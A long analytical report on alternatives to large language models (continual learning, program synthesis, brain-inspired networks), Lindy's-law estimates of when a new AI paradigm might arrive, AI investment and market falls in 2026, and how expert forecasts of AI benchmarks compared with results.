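The July figure is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figures are from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the December figures are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The months are taken from the dates of the reports.

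The setup affects scores so much because the standard one keeps only the notes a model writes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the model kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. Some of the early failure therefore came from losing information from earlier steps. But scores in the standard setup also rose about eightfold between GPT-5.6's result in July and Astra's in September, so the models improved too.

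None of this required the kind of learning that Sutton and Silver have in mind. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an LLM agent that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics card. The agent tests guesses about a game with short sequences of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Its weights never change during a game. For small turn-based games, at least, good notes are enough. The games are too short to show whether notes would also be enough for a job that takes years to learn.

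### Continual learning

Networks that keep learning have two problems. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned earlier, because the same weights store both. The other is *loss of plasticity*, in which a network that has been trained for a long time can hardly learn anything new. LLM developers mostly avoid both by training a model once and then freezing it, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the Hendrycks test.

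Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured loss of plasticity by giving a network thousands of image-sorting tasks, one after another. Accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a network without hidden layers. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, tracks how much each hidden unit contributes to the output and regularly resets a tiny share of the least useful units to random starting weights. In the version they published in Nature in 2024, the network kept learning through thousands of tasks.

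Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left another AI company, Keen Technologies, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Sutton wrote at the time that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient", according to Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). Oak Lab builds on what the founders call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance, so an agent must keep learning while it works. Their algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. By comparison, a single high-end AI chip of the kind AI labs were buying in 2023 draws about 700 watts.

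In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast by one of Oak Lab's investors, Sutton says that LLMs are about a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't establish this, because they tested whether the network could learn the next task, not whether it remembered earlier ones. Resetting units could even erase something useful. Perhaps tracking how useful each unit is can help protect important units as well as reset idle ones, but Oak Lab has yet to show this at scale.

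Researchers who work with LLMs are also trying to solve continual learning. In October 2025 a team at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and, for each new fact, updated only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. The model's score on a set of older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the new facts, and it learned the new facts equally well. The model was small and the facts were simple, but the experiment shows that continual learning does not obviously require giving up LLMs.

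### Program synthesis and neurosymbolic systems

Chollet prefers program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that turns every example input into the right output. Suppose a puzzle's examples turn 1 2 3 into 3 2 1 and 4 4 5 into 5 4 4. "Reverse the row" fits both examples, but so does "swap the first and last cells", and the two programs can give different outputs for a row of four cells. Systems usually choose the shorter program, and ARC allows two attempts per answer. People can read the resulting program, and if it is correct, it handles every new case, whereas an LLM that answers directly may get nine cases right and the tenth wrong.

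There are far too many possible programs to try them all, which is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. In January 2025 Chollet and Mike Knoop, who had created the ARC Prize, founded Ndea, a lab that aims to use a neural network to guide the search toward promising programs. Its approach belongs to the broad *neurosymbolic* family, which Marcus also favors.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025, allows a direct comparison of methods:

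| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | symbolic search with no neural network | 13.3% |
| Winning entry of 2025 | neural network | 24.0% |
| AlexNot plus the 2025 winner | symbolic and neural combined | 31.5% |
| ARCANA | program synthesis with a network of 48 million parameters | 32.5% |
| Frieder's agent | LLM of 176 billion parameters that writes and tests programs | 87.2% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, which evolves programs and keeps those that describe the examples most compactly. AlexNot costs $0.000035 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports the 2025 winner's score and its cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and their combined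 system beats either half alone. *ARCANA* (2026) achieved its score within the contest's limits of four modest graphics chips and 12 hours, using a network less than 1/3,000 the size of the LLM in Frieder's agent.

The LLM-based agent far outperforms the small systems, but it also does program synthesis. Several copies of the LLM each write a program, run it on the examples and fix it, and another agent then revises the results. The LLM guides the search as Chollet wanted, though he did not expect an LLM to fill that role. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC Grand Prize with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Three other teams passed 85%.

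The same combination works on ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues had LLMs write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Without changing any model's weights, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, and a pair of Claude models reached 99%.

Astra did something similar without outside software directing it. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models, though he doubts that the ability is robust outside tasks with checkable answers. He can fairly claim that symbols turned out to be useful, but he had also estimated a 90% chance that AI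 needed a paradigm shift, and a model that learns to write its own symbols hardly looks like one. OpenAI has disclosed too little about how Astra works to settle whether it contains anything more than an LLM.

### Brain-inspired networks

DeepSeek's main model of late 2024 trained on nearly 15 trillion words and word parts, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Many researchers take this difference as a sign that the brain uses a better learning method, and some try to copy parts of the brain's structure.

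The most discussed alternative was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. It has only 27 million parameters and two linked modules, one fast and one slow, modeled on the different speeds at which parts of the brain work. It scored about 40% on the original ARC puzzles after training on roughly 1,000 of them. OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit, but it was a far larger model trained on much of the internet.

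The ARC Prize team then tested which parts of the model mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well as the two modules, and most of the benefit came from running the network repeatedly to refine its answer. In October 2025 a researcher at Samsung kept the repeated refinement but replaced the brain-inspired design with a single network of 7 million parameters, which scored 45%. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, then matched both earlier results with a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Learning from little data evidently does not require the two brain-inspired modules.

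All these small networks can solve only ARC puzzles. The brain learns efficiently across everything a person does, and nobody has shown that the networks' methods also work for language or science. The networks also do much worse on the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where Vakde's scored 7%. A larger one, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.7% in 2026, according to Faisal, still less than half the score of the best LLM agents.

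### The money, and who moved

| Organization | Founded | Main method | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | 2024 | generated 3D worlds | joining AMD |
| Ndea | January 2025 | program synthesis | undisclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | learning from experience | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | around the end of 2025 | JEPA | $1.03 billion |
| Oak Lab | July 2026 | continual learning | undisclosed |

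Oak Lab announced its first funding round in November 2026, led by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners, but BetaKit could not learn the amount (*Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify*, 2026). The three rounds whose amounts were disclosed, for AMI Labs, Ineffable and Odyssey, total about $2.4 billion. OpenAI alone announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, more than 16 times as much, and the gap in spending on computing power is probably even wider.

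Alternatives to LLMs are not especially favored, even among new companies. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced that his 43-person company, Discovery Loop, had raised $1.2 billion within about three months of its founding. The company aims to use AI to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering, and does not present itself as a rejection of LLMs. LeCun is one of its investors.

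Still, a billion dollars is a lot for an unproven method. The Navy office that backed Rosenblatt's perceptron research could offer only $40,000 or $50,000. The billion dollars also came while LLMs were improving fast, so researchers and investors evidently do not need a failure to try something else. This supports premises 2 and 3 of the redirection argument. If LLMs stalled now, several alternatives would already have staff, computers and early results.

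But most of these founders did not change direction. Sutton has worked on reinforcement learning since around 1980, and LeCun and Silver have taken their longstanding ideas to new employers. Louis Castricato fits the argument better. He was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). It is still unknown how many of the thousands of people who build LLMs would follow him after a stall. The keenest believers in other methods have already left, so a stall might send fewer people to those methods than the argument assumes.

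Funding for the alternatives also depends on LLMs more than it appears to. Amazon, Nvidia and AMD all profit from demand for AI computing, so a crash in that demand would hurt the alternatives' backers too. The crash would also affect Ineffable directly, because it needs a great deal of computing power and has signed up for Nvidia's newest chips through Google Cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). However, a crash could make those chips cheaper, though Oak Lab would hardly need them if its methods work.

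### What the LLM developers have absorbed

LLM developers have taken over parts of nearly every approach described here, usually without the theory behind it:

| Idea | What LLM developers use | What they have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | rewards for correct answers during training | learning while in use |
| Continual learning | notes, files and condensed histories | lasting changes to the weights |
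| Program synthesis | models that write, run and correct code | separate search engines with guarantees |
| World models | video models such as Google's Genie 3, which generates worlds that users can explore | JEPA as the main training objective |

The right-hand column describes what the developers have disclosed, and they keep a lot secret. Developers can add most of the borrowed parts to an existing LLM without retraining it from the beginning. Learning in use is harder to add. A company can test a frozen model once and serve it to millions of people, but a model that kept learning would gradually become millions of different models, each of which could pick up mistakes or bad behavior. That is a commercial and safety problem as much as a scientific one, and it gives a small lab with no customers some room to get ahead.

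It is also harder to say who was right when systems built on language models absorb the alternatives. Frieder's agent writes programs, as Chollet recommended, and keeps explicit rules, as Marcus recommended. For each contest, one version of the agent uses weights trained by reinforcement learning, Sutton's field. The agent is built around an open LLM that the Chinese company Alibaba first trained to predict text.

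## Whether needing a new paradigm would delay AGI, 2025 to 2026

Alexander and Byrnes both argue that AGI need not be a long way off even if LLMs can't reach it. People who doubt LLMs often conclude that it must be, since nobody can schedule a breakthrough. Alexander thinks major advances in AI have come often enough to make another fairly likely within a few years. Byrnes thinks the right method would need little computing power and, once it started to work, so little further development that it could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years or less.

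### Alexander's estimate from Lindy's law

Alexander bases his estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He had defended the rule a week earlier in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with an example about geysers. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers learns that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and another ten minutes ago. The first is unlikely to erupt within the hour, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of an extremely long wait. The second probably will, because it seems to erupt every few minutes.

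To turn this into a formula, assume that the visitor arrives at a random moment between two eruptions. Call the time since the last eruption *s*. If the next one comes within a further time *t*, then at least *s*/(*s* + *t*) of the whole wait has already passed. A random arrival is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait, so

chance of the next event within *t* = *t* / (*s* + *t*)

This comes to 60/70, or 86%, for the second geyser and about one in 900 million for the first. The chance is 25% when *t* is a third of *s*, and 50% when *t* equals *s*.

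Alexander's argument about AI then goes as follows:

1. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote. The median wait for another advance as big is therefore nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.
2. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, 16 years before he wrote. For an advance of that size, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five.
3. So even someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should give it a 25% chance of arriving in three to five years. People who expect LLMs to become AGI think that will take about as long.
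4. Discoveries may get harder to find, but growing fields also attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. Because AI has grown unusually fast, he treats the Lindy figures as an upper bound on the wait.
5. If scaling stopped working, the labs would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, and would immediately give the best one enormous computing power.
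6. The best forecast is therefore to extend the trend in LLMs, even if LLMs themselves never become AGI.

A median wait of nine years is a very different forecast from "a few months of confusion". The labs could recover in months only if somebody had already invented the successor by the time LLMs stalled. The successor already existed before each of the earlier failures, but neural networks still needed another 26 years after backpropagation became widely known. If the labs had to wait for a discovery, progress might stop for years, and extending the LLM trend would give AGI dates that are too early.

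Alexander also applies Lindy's law to the trend itself. Counting from 2019, when many people think the scaling era began, he gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The same formula gives a 59% chance that it ends by 2036. So anyone who trusts Lindy's law enough to expect a new paradigm should also expect the present one to end fairly soon, though AGI might come first.

### How the assumptions change the estimate

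The date of the last comparable advance makes an enormous difference. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes training on human feedback, which produced chatbots, and reasoning before answering. Here is the formula applied to everything on the list:

| Last advance of the size AGI needs | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 0.7 years | 2 years | 83% |
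| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 1.3 years | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multilayer perceptron (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 23 years | about 70 years | 13% |

Lindy's law doesn't determine which row to use, so two people can apply the formula correctly and still disagree by decades. Someone who thinks LLMs are missing one clever addition will choose a row near the top, while someone who thinks the field was wrong to adopt neural networks will choose the bottom row or go back further.

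The list also contains a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. In 2009 the formula would have given a median wait of 42 years for the next big advance and a 2% chance that it would come in 2010, as it did. In 2011 the formula would have given a median wait of one year, but the transformer came six years later.

These misses don't refute the rule, because it is supposed to be right on average. In any gap, whether it lasts ten minutes or 100,000 years, the median date is too early during the first half and too late during the second, so a forecaster who looks at a random moment errs equally often in each direction. But the rule is well calibrated because it uses almost no information about AI, and a forecaster who knows something about the field should be able to do better.

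A simple alternative is to assume that a big advance is equally likely every year. Alexander's list has two advances of roughly the right size in the 59 years since 1967, deep learning and the transformer. At that rate, the chance of another by 2036 is 29%. Adding backpropagation, which Alexander leaves out although deep learning depends on it, raises the chance to 40%. Both figures are lower than the 53% from Lindy's law, but they give little reason to expect no big advance for decades.

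A bigger problem is that AGI may need several new ideas, and nobody knows how many. If it needs two advances as big as the transformer, and each has an independent 53% chance of being made by 2036, the chance of getting both by then is 28%. For three it is 15%, and for four 8%. If one, two, three and four are equally likely to be the number needed, the overall chance is 26%. The true figure could be higher, since a busy and well-funded field would probably make all the discoveries sooner. It could be lower if researchers can't look for the second idea until they have the first.

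Finally, somebody has to turn the invention into a working system. If that takes five years, as it did from the transformer to ChatGPT, a new paradigm must arrive by 2031 to produce AGI by 2036. The chance that one arrives in time falls from 53% to 5/14, or 36%.

Alexander expects a shorter delay now that the labs have already scaled up. But he lists reasoning and training on human feedback as landmark discoveries, and both came after the transformer, so the labs evidently had to find new ideas as well as buy chips. ChatGPT also wasn't AGI. If the next paradigm needs nine years, as long as LLMs had had by 2026, it would have to arrive within a year, and the chance drops to 10%.

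### Putting the two routes together

AGI could come from LLMs or, if they fall short, from something else. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore

*L* + (1 − *L*) × *N* × *E*

where *L* is the chance that LLMs get there by then. *N* is the chance that, if they don't, a new paradigm arrives and matures in time. *E* is the chance that this paradigm is enough for AGI, since an advance as big as the transformer might transform robotics, say, and still leave something missing.

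Two hypothetical forecasters both set *N* at 36%, based on Lindy's law with a five-year delay, and *E* at 50%. The first gives LLMs a 40% chance of reaching AGI by 2036, and the second gives them 5%. The table shows how much the total changes when only one input changes.

| Input that changes | LLM optimist | LLM skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 22% |
| *L*, from 20% to 60% (optimist) or from 0% to 10% (skeptic) | 34% to 67% | 18% to 26% |
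| *N*, from 13% (two advances needed) to 53% (one, with no delay) | 44% to 56% | 11% to 30% |
| *E*, from 25% to 75% | 45% to 56% | 13% to 30% |

The optimist's estimate depends far more on the prospects of LLMs than on anything else. Doubling or halving the speed of new paradigms hardly changes it, because a new paradigm matters only in the 60% of cases where LLMs fail. For the skeptic, nearly all the probability comes from new paradigms, so the main questions are how many ideas are missing and how long the delay after invention would be. People who dismiss LLMs and give a late date for AGI without discussing either question leave most of their forecast unexplained.

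The formula also requires *N* and *E* to be the chances *after LLMs have failed*. A failure might mean that intelligence is harder to build than it looked, in which case both should be lower. An estimate from Lindy's law can't reflect this, because it uses only the date of the last advance.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden arrival

Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and his main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million units with much the same structure. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing. About 25,000 genes have to specify the whole brain as well as the rest of the body. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution had not prepared them for rockets. He thinks LLM developers are making up for the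 missing algorithm with vast amounts of computing power and engineering.

He guesses that training a human-level system with the right algorithm would take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the human-level system would take about 2 × 10²². Training it would cost about $13,000 at the 2025 price quoted earlier for a training run the size of a human lifetime.

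He expects a new method to need a lot of work before it does anything impressive enough to look relevant to AGI. More unusually, he guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence might take only zero to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, which puts the corresponding work at millions of person-years. In calendar time, he expects the gap between the method seeming irrelevant and superintelligence to be at most about two years, and possibly almost nothing if a single training run passes both milestones.

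His reason is that LLMs learn largely by imitating human text. That makes them impressive early, but he thinks they then struggle to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing only against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled player, but little more to become far better than any human. A brain-like AI might similarly look useless for most of its development and impress people only after the hardest work was done.

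If Byrnes is right, forecasters could not predict the date of AGI by extrapolating from progress in LLMs or from the modest results of small laboratories. His 2025 forecast of 5 to 25 years therefore rests on rough arguments. He considers 5 years possible because LLMs went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning as a whole was a minor research area in 2012. But people have been trying for decades to work out how the cortex learns, without success, so another 25 years of failure is easy to imagine.

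The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Companies have a strong incentive to look for a method that would cut their costs a thousandfold, and hugely profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them many years before.

Byrnes concedes that it is rare, but offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. Nothing like today's AI industry was looking for any of these. Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect is a better example. Researchers were confused about the subject for decades before Pearl and others provided a simple framework.

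Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A $1 million prize hadn't produced a proof, but he pointed out that the proof might still turn out to be short. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the first proof with the company's Claude model and released it in November 2026. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it fills about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The community that maintains the checking software has "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Someone may yet find a shorter proof, but for now the example better supports the other side, because the only known proof is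 so long.

Byrnes's best answer is still the brain, which proves that a learning algorithm exists that can do what LLMs can't, such as learn for decades from little data. That doesn't mean the algorithm is simple in the relevant sense or that people can find it soon, since it evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The low estimate of the computing power needed is also doubtful. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections needs one byte of memory, a model of the brain would fill the memory of about 3,000 top gaming graphics cards from 2025. Byrnes could reply that most connections need less than a byte, but nobody knows whether they do.

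Critics also point out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does and none is much better, which suggests that scale matters more than design. This is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, since all these networks learn in much the same way and might share the same limitation. The brain-inspired networks of 2025 don't support his view, though, because an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well.

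His claims about speed need much more evidence than his claim that a better algorithm exists. If he is wrong only about speed, the brain-like algorithm is another new paradigm that still needs years of development.

### Whether a new paradigm could produce AGI by 2032

Late in 2025, a skeptic who debated Byrnes on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. The skeptic's definition of AGI required a system to match people in reliability, creativity, learning from few examples, and coping with new problems. The skeptic argued that LLMs will not meet that standard and that no other method will meet it in time.

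Some of the evidence for the first part has since weakened. The skeptic noted that the best AI systems scored under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people can solve, and expected no rapid improvement at tasks that require an AI to act on its own. A year later, the winning ARC entry scored 91.25%.

The second part doesn't depend on LLMs. The skeptic argued that even if someone discovered the right paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within seven years of the first paper. Byrnes answered that in 2018, LLMs were the subject of a paper or two, and experts could not build an AI that passed an eighth-grade science test. Seven years later, there were 40,000 papers, and LLMs could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought this justified roughly even odds, and certainly more than 10%, that a new paradigm could go from obscurity to AGI in seven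 years.

The skeptic replied that LLMs had still not become AGI after those seven years. Even people who expected them to do so soon thought it would take another two to seven years, or 9 to 14 in total. The inventors of rival methods don't promise anything faster. LeCun published his research plan in 2022 and said in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least another decade and "probably much more". Sutton, who also published a plan in 2022, gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, and building it might take longer.

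The skeptic has the stronger argument here, but a 0.1% limit on the chance of AGI by 2032 is far too confident. By Lindy's law, the chance of another transformer-sized advance by 2032 is 40%, or 10% if it needs five years to mature. If only one in ten such advances were enough for AGI, the 10% figure would imply a 1% chance of AGI by 2032 even without LLMs, which is ten times the skeptic's limit. The skeptic admitted that the low figure rested on intuition from watching AI progress. Most of any reasonable chance of AGI by 2032 still has to come from LLMs, because a method that nobody has yet developed would have very little time to produce it.

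### Whether money, people and computing power would stay

In an essay on Lindy's law, Alexander warns against assuming that one technology will always replace another. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record then stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometers per hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. AI progress might stop in the same way if investors left after a plateau, as they partly did after the failures of the 1970s and 1980s.

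The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 gives some idea of how investors might behave. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) describes the first drop in the table below, Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) describes the second, and EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) describes the third.

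| Date (2026) | What fell | What worried investors |
|---|---|---|
| October 30 | Nasdaq, by more than 3.5% | the cost of AI and whether it would pay off |
| November 5 | S&P 500, by 4.4% | voters' support for limits on data centers |
| December 4 | Nasdaq, by nearly 2%, and Nvidia, by 7.36% | whether revenue could cover infrastructure commitments |

The November drop was the worst. An index of chip makers' shares fell by as much as 11.2% during the day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record high.

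The models were improving quickly at the time, so none of this was a reaction to a technical stall. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that the November sell-off came two days after voters rejected data centers. Money can therefore become scarcer while the technology is doing well. Investors who are this nervous during rapid progress would presumably react much more strongly to a lasting plateau. The first two premises of the redirection argument would then conflict, because the failure that frees researchers to try something else would also take away some of their funding.

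A fall in share prices leaves companies with the money they have already raised but makes the next round more expensive, especially for companies that borrow. That is why CoreWeave's insurance costs matter more than one day's stock market losses. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drop Exposes Questions Over AI Spending and Power Demand* (2026) cautions that market data alone doesn't establish a broader shift in investors' thinking, even though the Nasdaq closed on November 16 more than 10% below its October peak.

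Long-term commitments to buy or rent computing power would have mixed effects. Existing data centers would still be there after a crash. UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028, Reuters reports. Even if developers lost all of that, the other 70% would add to what exists. But labs would still have to pay for their commitments. A lab with falling revenue would need its chips for paying customers and might cut speculative research first. If the lab went bankrupt, its creditors would probably rent out the chips cheaply, which would help small groups with new ideas but do little for the lab's own researchers.

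How much a crash in AI spending would delay a new paradigm depends on how much computing power that paradigm needs. If spending fell by 99% from $1 trillion, the remaining $10 billion could still pay for 50,000 training runs at $200,000 each, with each run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. A crash would hardly delay a method that works at that scale, but it would badly delay one that needs as much computing power as the largest LLMs, because few organizations could then afford to test it.

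The equipment and skills also have to suit the new method. Byrnes points out that software for spreading a calculation over thousands of chips, recovering from crashes and tracking experiments is now much better, and that many more people know how to use it. Some of this software works for almost any program. For example, JAX, a library Google developed for machine learning, already runs many calculations that have nothing to do with neural networks. Earlier cloud computing tools also helped LLM developers, although their makers had other uses in mind.

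The skeptic in the debate doubted that tools built for deep learning would help much outside it. That seems right for the most specialized tools. A lab that abandoned LLMs for program search could keep its data centers and many of its engineers, but it would have little use for code that makes transformers run faster or for its staff's knowledge of how to prepare training text. Trained LLMs might remain useful as assistants to the new system, as they already are in the best program-writing agents. Switching to a different kind of neural network would preserve far more of the investment, so labs have a financial reason to try that first, even if a method further from deep learning is more promising.

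The backlash against data centers could also redirect research even if LLMs don't fail. Limits on construction make scaling harder and low-power methods more attractive. Oak Lab's planned 20-watt agent, for example, would not need a new data center. These limits could make a new paradigm arrive sooner, but they would slow any successor that needed to scale.

In the Lindy calculation, a loss of resources mostly lengthens the time between invention and AGI. If that time is five years, a transformer-sized advance has a 36% chance of arriving early enough to produce AGI by 2036. If a crash lengthened it to eight years, the chance would fall to 18%.

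## How forecasts compared with results, 2025 to October 2026

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes, but many forecasts of test scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries can already be checked. Most researchers, superforecasters and members of the public underestimated what AI would achieve in 2025 and 2026. That makes it more plausible that experts' dates for AGI are also too late, though it is far from proof.

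### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the recruitment lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, were twice as common among respondents as among those first invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving these respondents less weight, and the results barely changed.

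Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP asks mostly about events that anyone can check within a few years. Panelists see the rules for settling each question. For a quantity such as a test score, they give the values they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and superforecasters spent 90.

The institute also rewards accuracy, using scoring rules under which honesty pays. For a yes-or-no question, one such rule sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and says so expects a penalty of

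0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

Saying 50% would raise the expected penalty to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.20.

Rewarding accuracy is harder when the question is vague. The institute wrote three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and chose the panel itself to judge which one came true. Panelists therefore predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick each scenario in 2030. On average, the experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

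The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario. A reader objected, in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to pick "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. She should predict an average share of 26%, though the most likely share is 10%. If she misreads the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress, she'll answer 20%. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question.

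The institute corrected its wording but defended the question, because it wants to identify good forecasters and can't score opinions for accuracy. That defense is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone interpret the 23%.

The same reader also complained that someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 had no option lower than the slow scenario. This complaint matters more for the possibility of a plateau. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. A co-author of the report replied that panelists only had to choose the *best* match, and that some thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If panelists disagree that much about what the scenario means, the 28% isn't a usable expert estimate of the chance of a plateau.

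These problems affect one question out of 18, and the forecasts below have plain numerical answers.

### Test scores

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of unpublished math problems that typically take specialists hours or days. A program can check the answers, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The best recorded score was 19% when the LEAP survey included the benchmark in summer 2025.

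| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | similar to experts | 27% | 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |

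The FrontierMath forecasts are from Murphy and colleagues, and the results are from an October 2026 scorecard by Todd, who is a LEAP panelist. The time horizon figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The experts greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, even allowing for the uncertainty they expressed. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, but AI passed 93% more than four years before then. Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 was among the more optimistic, but it was also years too late.

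An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, an independent evaluator, measures it on software tasks. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, panelists saw a figure of 1.5 hours for 80% success. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two forecasts. Experts also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which would take 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours in roughly four years. The Mythos result completed the first doubling within three weeks of the survey's opening.

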